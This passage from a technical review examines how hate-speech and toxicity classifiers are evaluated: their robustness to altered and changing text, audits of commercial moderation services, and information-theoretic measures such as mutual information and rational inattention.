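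Di Bonaventura and colleagues then checked whether a model's rank on ordinary benchmarks predicts its rank in these experiments. They chose four static benchmarks, whose texts carry no dates, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 90% confidence intervals are in brackets:

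| Static benchmark | Posts by year | New words |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

All eight intervals include zero, so the data don't show that the best models on static benchmarks do worse on changing language. They do make a strong positive correlation unlikely in most cases, which is a problem for anyone who picks a model by its static benchmark score. Scores on the static benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.36 on average.

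The Reddit posts differ from the static benchmarks in source and labellers as well as date, and any of these differences could explain why the models rank differently. Four of the 20 models had also trained on earlier rounds of Dynabench, which may have helped them only on that benchmark.

### Harmful sentences in long inputs

Most tests give a classifier one short text at a time. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested how well models find harmful sentences among many harmless ones, as they might appear in a discussion thread. They drew sentences at random from three datasets, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and combined them into numbered lists. Three open models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long in the main experiments, and 5% to 50% of their sentences were harmful. The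 researchers ran each setting 128 times with different random sentences.

The researchers first gave the models the sentences one at a time, and all three models flagged too many. In the hate speech dataset, Llama caught 89% of the hateful sentences but labeled 71% of all sentences hateful, when only 38% were. In the toxic comment dataset, it caught 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic.

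The models flagged sentences less readily when they appeared in a long list. The number they flagged was close to the true number of harmful sentences, but they often flagged the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how common harmful sentences are but doesn't give it enough evidence to identify each one.

Three features of the list affected the results:

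- **Dilution.** With the number of harmful sentences fixed, adding harmless ones made the models miss more of the harmful sentences. A larger share of their flags was also wrong.
- **Share.** Models caught more of the harmful sentences as these became more common in the list. Macro-F1 was highest when about a quarter of the list was harmful, then levelled off or fell because the models began to flag more harmless sentences.
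- **Position.** Detection was generally best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last third. Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better in the middle on two of the datasets.

A classifier that is unaffected by typing errors could still miss an unaltered harmful sentence because it comes late in a long list. If a platform puts many posts into one prompt to save money, the decision about one post could therefore depend on the posts around it.

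The random lists isolate these effects well, but they don't read like real conversations. In a real thread, an earlier reply might make a later insult easier to understand, or show that it was a joke. The three models are also small, and the performance of larger models that handle long inputs better may drop much less.

Implicit hate was harder to detect than explicit hate in both settings. When Qwen judged sentences from the offensive-language dataset one at a time, it caught 87% of the explicit cases and 59% of the implicit ones. Length does not cause this difference, so shortening the input would not remove it.

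### Altered toxic text in Chinese

Written Chinese allows a word to be altered in ways that an alphabet does not, because each character has a visual form and a sound as well as a meaning. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, built a benchmark from 2,533 toxic sentences. They altered only the toxic words, changing 28% of the characters on average, and four native speakers rated how readable the results were. The researchers dropped those that scored below 3 out of 5, which left 20,087 altered sentences.

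Nine language models then labelled the plain and the altered sentences. The table groups the alterations by what they exploit and gives the average percentage of toxic sentences that a model detected when the prompt was in Chinese:

| Model | Plain text | Visual form | Sound | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92 | 76 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 78 | 64 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83 | 66 | 52 | 62 |
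| Qwen-turbo | 91 | 88 | 80 | 90 |
| All nine models | 86 | 76 | 62 | 76 |

Sound-based alterations reduced detection the most for every model. Ranking the models on plain text would again have been misleading. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest detection rate for toxic sentences in plain text, about ten points above GPT-4o, but scored slightly below GPT-4o after every kind of alteration. Models from Chinese companies had no consistent advantage over American ones, although Alibaba's Qwen-turbo was the most robust model tested.

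The language of the prompt made a large difference. Switching to an English prompt lowered GPT-4o's detection rate on plain text only from 81% to 77%, but lowered its average on altered text from 73% to 44%. The alterations therefore reduced detection by about 9 points with the other prompt and 33 with the English one. A test on clean text alone would have suggested that the choice of prompt hardly mattered, so a robustness figure for a prompted classifier applies to the model and the prompt together.

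Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on as few as ten altered sentences, and its detection rate rose above 95% on all three alterations they tested. But the share of ordinary harmless sentences that it flagged also rose, from 2.7% to 31%, and using 20 or 40 examples did not solve the problem. The fine-tuning seems to have made the model more likely to flag sentences in general.

Putting examples in the prompt worked better by these measures. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose to between 87% and 92%, while false alarms rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%. But when people checked the model's explanations, it had misread the altered text in 30% to 73% of the cases they examined, depending on the alteration, so it often gave the right label for the wrong reason. The harmless sentences used to count false alarms were also unaltered, although people often use playful spellings in harmless posts.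 A model that treats any odd spelling as a sign of toxicity would therefore score well on this test, as it would on HateCheck's spelling tests.

### A random day on Twitter

In all these experiments, researchers selected or constructed the texts. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead randomly sampled tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three people labelled every tweet. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

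The researchers ran the same classifiers on these tweets, on HateCheck and on academic datasets, which are labelled collections from earlier studies. They measured average precision, which is the share of flagged posts that are really hateful, summarised over all possible thresholds for flagging a post. It was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Average precision depends on how common hateful texts are, so this drop doesn't by itself show that a classifier is worse at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. A classifier that ranked texts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts, which is about two thirds on HateCheck but 0.7% on the tweets. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half the posts are hateful, 90% of its flags are correct. Among 10,000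 posts of which 70 are hateful, the same classifier catches 63 and wrongly flags 993, so only 6% of its flags are correct even though its error rates are unchanged. The low precision is still a serious problem for a platform, because the wrong flags affect the people who wrote those 993 posts.

Rarity is one of several causes. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and made up nearly a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers scored highest. Political hate was also much more common on Twitter than in most academic datasets, and classifiers did better where the targets of hate on Twitter were more like those in the datasets (a correlation of 0.76). Having more labelled examples in a language made no significant difference.

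The order of the classifiers also depended on the test. These are the average precision figures for English:

| Classifier | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B, prompted | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |
| Best open trained classifier | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| Perspective | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |

Llama beat the best open trained classifier by six points on HateCheck but scored only about half as high as that classifier on the random tweets. This evidence is fairly weak because only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful, and the researchers picked the trained classifier by its performance on the tweets, which favours it. Both prompted models were also small ones from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how a large current model would compare. But it shows why a high HateCheck score is not a good reason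 to choose a classifier for live posts.

The tweets presumably contain many natural typing errors, but without a corrected version of each tweet, nobody can tell how much of the poor performance comes from noise. Experiments that add noise to a text can measure this, though on less realistic material.

Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the public classifiers they tested were too inaccurate to remove posts on their own, and calculated how much work it would take people to check the flagged tweets. Catching more than 80% of the hate would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, which for English alone was 5.1 million in a day. If people reviewed only 1%, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries.

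## 2025: Audits comparing commercial moderation systems

Publishers and smaller platforms often buy moderation as a service. Outsiders can test such a service only by sending it texts and looking at the scores. Two research teams published large audits of this kind in 2025. One used existing collections of posts, and the other used sentences built for its audit.

### Error rates of five services

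For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results.

The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains short posts; the hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, and ToxiGen is partly machine-written. The researchers kept only texts whose label at least three annotators agreed on, so many of the hardest cases are probably missing.

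Each service returns a score for each of several categories, and the categories differ between providers. For each dataset, the researchers chose the categories that fitted its labels best and used the highest of those scores. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of hateful texts that the service missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged:

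| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 20 / 44 | 8 / 8 |
| OpenAI | 54 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 9 / 41 | 26 / 17 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 42 | 21 / 3 |
| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 10 / 61 | 28 / 20 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 2 / 58 |

One cell differs from the published figure. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI missed 33% of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but this doesn't fit the accuracy (70.3%) and false positive rate (5.6%) they report for the same test. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, those two figures imply a miss rate of about 54%.

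Four of the five services missed more than half of the hate in ToxiGen. On HateXplain they mostly made the opposite error, wrongly flagging harmless posts, and even the best of them flagged 41% of those posts. Google's service missed almost nothing on Civil Comments, but only because it flagged more than half of the harmless comments.

Perspective did far better on Civil Comments than on the other datasets. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so the result may be weak evidence of how well Perspective handles unfamiliar text. Amazon did equally well on Civil Comments, and other providers could also have trained on it because it is public.

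### Groups and identity words

To compare groups, the researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a service gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and the measure doesn't depend on any threshold. For each group, half of the texts concerned that group and the other half came from the whole dataset. These are the percentages for ToxiGen:

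| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Black people | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled people | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Women | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish people | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latin American people | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslims | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

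OpenAI's results varied least between groups. Google's service did no better than guessing for three of the eight groups, and it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Four services had their best results on texts about women, and OpenAI had its worst, but ToxiGen had only 202 such texts.

A gap between two groups does not prove that a service treats them differently, because the texts about one group may be harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they swapped one identity term for another and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. They applied 34 pairs of terms to 25,738 simple template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. For example, "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

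Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every sample and for every service. "Gay" had a particularly large effect, raising the score by 0.24 on average compared with its counterpart, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latin American people often lowered the score, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers replaced "latino" with "white man", which also adds a gender. Scores from OpenAI's endpoint changed least overall when terms were swapped. Effects were generally smaller in hateful sentences, probably because the scores were already close to the maximum.

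In the third experiment, the researchers examined the mistakes using SHAP, a method that hides words in different combinations to estimate how much each one contributed to a score. Among the 50 word groups that contributed most to Google's false alarms, 26 named an identity. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered scores, which let some hateful texts pass.

Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged and 1,086 missed texts and recorded the apparent reason for each error. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the wrongly flagged texts. Among the missed texts, 19–28% were implicit hate and 8–15% referred to the group by an unfamiliar name or paraphrase. The two researchers disagreed with the labels on another 7–12% of the missed texts, in which they found no hate, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower than those published.

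Unusual spelling accounted for at most 3% of the hateful texts that any service missed. This percentage depends partly on how many hateful texts in the sample were misspelled, so it doesn't show that the services cope well with typing errors. The sample came from HateXplain and ToxiGen, and ToxiGen's machine-written texts probably contain few typing errors. If only 3% of the hateful texts had unusual spelling, a service could miss all of them and still produce a figure like this. Perspective had earlier missed about a quarter of the hateful texts in HateCheck's spelling tests.

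### A million constructed sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: the OpenAI and Mistral moderation endpoints, four prompted classifiers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective.

They built their sentences with a factorial design, which combines every option for one part of the sentence with every option for the others. A sentence began with "All" or "Some", followed by one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase such as "are criminals". It could end there or continue with one of 70 calls for hostility or violence. The number of hostile sentences was

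2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500,

where 71 is the 70 endings plus the option of having none. (The paper gives the number of hostile phrases as 55, but only 54 produces its total.) Positive and neutral sentences about the same groups brought the collection to about 1.34 million.

The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint to 0.514 for Perspective. Mistral Large averaged 0.797 and GPT-4o 0.569, and the other three systems averaged between 0.583 and 0.714. The systems differed even more in how widely their scores spread. The middle half of the scores from Mistral's endpoint covered a range of only 0.014, so at least half the sentences received almost the same high score. For OpenAI's endpoint, that range was 0.747, about three quarters of the scale.

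The standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed more on sentences about sexual orientation, which averaged 0.822 (standard deviation 0.194), than on sentences about interest groups, such as animal rights activists, which averaged 0.500 (standard deviation 0.311).

Fasching and Lelkes are partly right to interpret these differences as inconsistent protection, but some probably follow from how the providers define their categories. OpenAI's guide to its endpoint limits the hate category to characteristics such as race, religion and disability, and counts abuse of other groups, "for example, chess players", as harassment. OpenAI's endpoint gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814 and those about "woke people" 0.417, while Mistral's gave them 0.970 and 0.943. A platform that wants to protect only certain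 characteristics might prefer OpenAI's pattern.

A high average isn't necessarily a good result either. The hostile phrases include "are too sensitive" and "don't work hard enough", and few people would call it hate speech to say that some college students are too sensitive. No annotators labelled the finished sentences, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the systems disagree than that any particular system is wrong.

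Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Which score is right depends on whether praising a hate group is itself hateful. The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences containing a racial slur for Black people. Depending on the slur, Claude's averages ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142.

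The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered little. In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, and each model's answers agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kumarage and colleagues had found larger prompt effects with GPT-3.5 on HateCheck, but agreement is easier on short, openly hostile sentences. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its average less reliable.

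### What a score of 0.6 means

The seven systems' scores measure different things. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category. The chat models were prompted to rate hate speech from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate and 10 extreme, so their scores describe severity. The published spreads for these models are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that Fasching and Lelkes converted the ratings with (rating − 1) / 9. A score of 0.6 would then correspond to a rating of about 6.4. A moderation endpoint can therefore give a mildly hateful text a high score while a chat model gives it a low one, even if the two systems agree about the text.

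Perspective's scores need a different interpretation again because, according to Hartmann and colleagues in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. If 60% of the texts scoring 0.6 in that dataset were toxic, the odds of toxicity at that score would be 1.5 to 1. On a platform where 1% of posts are toxic, the odds for a post with the same score would be 1.5 × 1/99, or a probability of about 1.5%.

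Fasching and Lelkes also inferred the endpoints' undocumented cutoffs by comparing scores with decisions. Mistral's endpoint flags a text scoring above 0.629, and OpenAI's flags one above roughly 0.40. Mistral's higher cutoff doesn't make it more lenient, because its scores are also much higher. The chat models had no fixed cutoff. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost any sentence containing certain slurs, whatever rating they gave it, but needed a higher rating to flag sentences about other groups.

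On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Its scores separated the two groups much better than its decisions did. A lower cutoff would have caught many of the missed texts but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers gave customers little or no guidance on choosing a cutoff.

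The cutoff also affects how robust a classifier appears. Take five hateful posts with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and five harmless ones with scores of 0.7, 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If noise lowers every score by 0.15, the two endpoints' cutoffs give these results:

| Cutoff | Hate missed, clean | Hate missed, noisy | Wrongly flagged, clean | Wrongly flagged, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
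| 0.629 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

With the higher cutoff, noise doesn't make the classifier miss more hateful posts, because it had already missed the ones with middling scores. A fairer comparison would set each service's cutoff on clean text, for instance so that every service wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, and keep it fixed as the noise increases.

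Both audits used each text with only the errors it already contained, and the constructed sentences presumably contained none. Neither audit increased the noise step by step, as the July 2026 comparison of OpenAI and Google models does. But the word-swap experiment suggests that the effect of a typing error on these services depends heavily on which word contains it, so an average over random errors could hide a lot of variation between posts.

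### Undisclosed versions

Hartmann and colleagues also searched each provider's documentation for details of the model behind the service:

| Service | Model | Model date | Version of the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not disclosed | 1 March 2023 | text-moderation-001 |
| Perspective | type only (multilingual BERT) | not disclosed | v1alpha1 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 28 August 2023 | v2 |
| Amazon | not disclosed | not disclosed | 2017-11-27 |
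| Microsoft | not disclosed | not disclosed | v1.0 |

The last column is of limited use because a provider can replace the model without changing the interface. The dates also need care. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* show that the second version of the interface entered public preview on 28 August 2023, but that doesn't establish when Google trained the moderation model. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language v2 API* offers two moderation models, "v1" and "v2", and uses the older one by default.

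Researchers disagree about what kind of model Perspective is. Fasching and Lelkes describe one that reads individual characters and has no fixed vocabulary, while Hartmann and colleagues list models based on BERT, which normally divides text into subwords. The difference matters for a study of typing errors because a typo changes how a word splits into subwords.

Updating a model can change its scores by more than the effect a researcher wants to measure. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers used Perspective to rescore a well-known collection of prompts after Jigsaw had retrained the model without a public version number. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a benchmark that relied on Perspective. If someone had scored clean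 posts before the retraining and misspelled copies after it, the update could have looked like a severe loss of robustness. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending the clean and noisy versions of each post at the same time.

Fasching and Lelkes used "omni-moderation-latest", a name that refers to whichever version of OpenAI's moderation model is current. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating.

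### What has happened to the audited services

Of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, one has already shut down the audited models and two more are due to close. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the text-moderation models and omni-moderation as their replacement. OpenAI's results in the two audits can't be used to compare the two model generations, because the texts were different and the constructed sentences had no human labels.

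Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, the month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its successor, Azure AI Content Safety, returns severity levels and supports more than 100 languages. The old service's AI classifiers worked only in English, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. A customer who switches to Azure AI Content Safety has to choose new cutoffs, and the audit's error rates no longer apply.

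Amazon has closed three Comprehend features to new customers, but the rest, including toxicity detection, are unaffected, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* still explains how to send text for moderation. Neither page shows that the service still uses the same model as in 2024.

The chat models in the other audit include GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down two versions of it for developers on 14 January 2027 and recommends the much newer GPT-6 Luna instead.

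Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, ahead of the service's closure at the end of the year. To preserve some of its output, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective, but only on the unaltered texts.

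## 2024 to 2026: Measuring classifiers by information and attention

The 2025 audits reported two error rates per dataset for each service, which would mean 22 numbers per model at eleven noise levels. *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026), which tested four commercial models at those levels, therefore uses two summary measures besides accuracy. The first, mutual information, measures how much information a classifier's label gives about the true label. The second, the unit information cost λ, comes from an economic theory called rational inattention and depends on more assumptions.

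### Mutual information

Write Y for a text's true label and A for the label that the classifier assigns. Their mutual information is

I(Y;A) = Σ P(y,a) · log [P(y,a) / (P(y)·P(a))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of true and assigned label. P(y,a) is the share of texts with that combination, P(y) the share with that true label, and P(a) the share that receives that assigned label. If the classifier ignores the text, P(y,a) equals P(y)·P(a) every time, so each logarithm is zero and so is the sum. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). When half the texts are hateful, a perfect classifier reaches 1 bit.

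Here are four invented classifiers, each labelling 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts:

| Classifier | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts passed | Accuracy | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80 | 80 | 80% | 0.28 |
| Strict | 100 | 60 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Lenient | 60 | 100 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Reversed | 20 | 20 | 20% | 0.28 |

For the strict classifier, 50% of all posts are hateful and flagged, 20% are harmless and flagged, and 30% are harmless and passed. It flags 70% of posts in total, so

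I = 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.35) + 0.3·log₂(0.3/0.15) ≈ 0.40 bits.

The strict classifier is as accurate as the even one, but its labels carry more information because every post it passes is harmless. A platform could leave those posts alone and send only the flagged ones to reviewers. With the even classifier, one in five labels of either kind is wrong.

In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service and Perspective both had a balanced accuracy of about 62% on ToxiGen, but Perspective missed far more hate and almost never flagged a harmless text. Their error rates imply that Google's labels carried about 0.05 bits of information and Perspective's about 0.11. A text that Perspective flagged was almost certainly hateful, whereas a flag from Google's service was only weak evidence of hate.

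A platform that wants to catch most hate speech might still prefer Google's service. Mutual information doesn't reflect which mistakes matter more. The strict and lenient classifiers in the table get the same value although they make opposite errors. Swapping the labels doesn't change the value either, as the reversed classifier shows, so mutual information is best read alongside the error rates.

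The information measure also depends on how common hateful posts are. If only 1% of posts are hateful, a perfect classifier reaches just 0.08 bits, because there is little uncertainty to remove. Two values are comparable only if the test sets have similar shares of hateful posts.

Noise can reduce mutual information faster than accuracy. In the invented example near the start, noise lowered accuracy from 90% to 80%, while mutual information fell 40%, from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. Part of the difference is due to scale, since guessing on a balanced test gives 50% accuracy but no mutual information.

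### Attention weights and attention entropy

Mutual information uses only a classifier's inputs and labels. With access to the model's internal computations, researchers can also look at its attention weights. These belong to the transformer, the design behind current language models. As the model processes a token, it computes a score sᵢ for how well each available token i matches what the current one needs, and turns the scores into weights:

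αᵢ = exp(sᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/√d).

Here d is the number of entries in each vector that the model compares to get the scores. This formula, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The model then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer does this in several parallel units called attention heads, each with its own weights.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights:

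H(α) = −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ.

With four tokens and equal weights, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.24 bits. A wide spread is not necessarily a sign that the model was unsure, whether because of misspelled words or for another reason.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared several internal signals with GPT-4's ratings of answers from two small chat models. Attention entropy, averaged over all heads, correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other. The entropy of the model's next-word probabilities correlated much more strongly, at 0.42 and 0.55.

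Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, had more success with a related measure, 1 − Σαᵢ², which is also larger when the weights are more spread out. They propose that training stabilises the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so diffuse attention suggests that the model has learned the relevant facts less well. Averaged over five models and five datasets, the measure separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.736, where guessing gives 0.5. This was the highest average among the methods that needed no training of their own, although one of the others did better on Gemma-4-12B and another on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were question answering, fact checking and mathematics, so the result may not carry over to hate speech.

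### Do the weights explain a decision?

An attention head's weights show how it combined information from different tokens, but the largest weights aren't necessarily the reasons for the model's decision. For example, a slur that received most of a moderation classifier's attention weight would seem to explain the label, whether or not it did.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. In their experiments, attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions. If a model would give the same label while attending mainly to other words, the original weights are a doubtful explanation of that label.

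Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with equal weights and a check on how much the weights vary between training runs. In another, they fixed the attention weights from a trained model in a simpler one. Alternative weights like those Jain and Wallace had found did badly on this test, which suggests the original weights carried useful information about the task. This result weakens the case against attention but doesn't establish that the weights explain any particular decision.

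Both papers focused on older networks that read a text word by word, rather than on transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) made the more practical objection that researchers who want to know which words mattered for a prediction already have methods designed for that, called saliency methods, and have little reason to prefer attention weights. SHAP, which Hartmann and colleagues used in their audit, has the same aim and needs only the scores a service returns. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the dispute was unlikely to end soon.

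Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used mutual information to study the question. Their networks turned each word into an internal representation, then used attention to combine these representations into a prediction. For every text, they ranked the representations by attention weight. They then estimated how much information the representations at each rank carried about the network's output, and checked whether ranking by information gave the same order as ranking by weight.

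The rank correlation between the two orders depended heavily on the type of attention. Across 11 datasets and three kinds of network, it averaged 0.80 for additive attention, an older type, and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the type used in transformers. Additive attention also seems to have learned where the information was. The correlation fell on every dataset when the researchers fixed the attention weights and retrained the rest of the network, but on none when they fixed the representations and retrained only the attention. The weights were least reliable as a guide when they were close together, so their order probably means little in a head with high attention entropy.

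Zhao and Abdi cite this work when they describe attention as the process by which a transformer acquires information. The work gives limited support for that description, because none of the networks was a transformer and the type of attention closest to a transformer's did worst. Wen and colleagues also note that their analysis connects the output to the representations just before the attention step, not to the words in the text.

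The dispute has little practical effect for the main commercial models, because their providers don't give customers access to the attention weights. Zhao and Abdi therefore draw their conclusions about "attention" only from the models' labels, using an economic theory of human choice.

### Rational inattention

The economist Christopher Sims developed rational inattention to describe people who cannot process all the information available to them. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modeled a person's actions as depending on observations only through a communication channel of limited capacity. Information theory defines a channel's capacity as the maximum mutual information between its input and output.

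*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applied the idea to choices between separate options. An early summary of that work (Matějka and McKay, 2011) gives the example of an employer who can interview candidates before hiring one. More interviews make a good choice more likely but take time, so the employer has to decide how much to learn as well as whom to hire.

In the version that Zhao and Abdi build on, the decision maker labels a text as hateful or harmless, earns a reward r for a correct label and earns nothing for a wrong one. Each unit of information about the text costs λ. The decision maker chooses how much to learn so as to maximise

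r · (probability of a correct label) − λ · (mutual information).

The simplest case has two equally likely states, hateful and harmless. Nothing distinguishes the two states except their names, so the best strategy has the same accuracy P in both. As in the table of invented classifiers, the mutual information then depends only on P. In nats, it is

I = ln 2 + P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

This is zero when P = 0.5 and reaches ln 2, or 1 bit, when P = 1. The decision maker therefore maximises

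rP − λ[ln 2 + P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)].

A little more accuracy adds r to the reward per unit of P and λ[ln P − ln(1 − P)] to the cost. At the best P the two are equal, which gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = r/λ.

With r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the ratio r/λ is 2 and P is e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. Guessing would earn 0.5 with no deduction for information. Perfect accuracy would earn 1 minus a deduction of 0.35, leaving 0.65, while 88% accuracy earns 0.88 minus 0.16, leaving 0.72. The decision maker still makes some mistakes because the deduction for eliminating them would exceed the added reward.

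| λ (with r = 1) | Accuracy | Information learned (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.04 |

Researchers can also calculate λ from a classifier's accuracy. An accuracy of 90% gives λ = 0.46, and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.72. In this simplest case, λ adds no information beyond accuracy, because each determines the other. The labels determine only the ratio r/λ, so researchers have to choose a value for r, usually 1, to calculate λ. If they calculated λ separately at each noise level, it would rise as accuracy fell. Zhao and Abdi instead estimate one λ per model across all noise levels by adding a hiding rate, the probability that noise makes a hateful text look harmless.

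When the two states aren't equally likely, the more general rule of Matějka and McKay applies:

P(label | truth) = P(label)·e^(u/λ) / Σ P(label′)·e^(u′/λ).

Here u is the reward for giving that label to that kind of text, P(label) is how often the decision maker uses the label overall, and the sum covers both labels. If harmless posts are more common, "harmless" becomes the default, and the decision maker needs evidence from the post to choose the other label.

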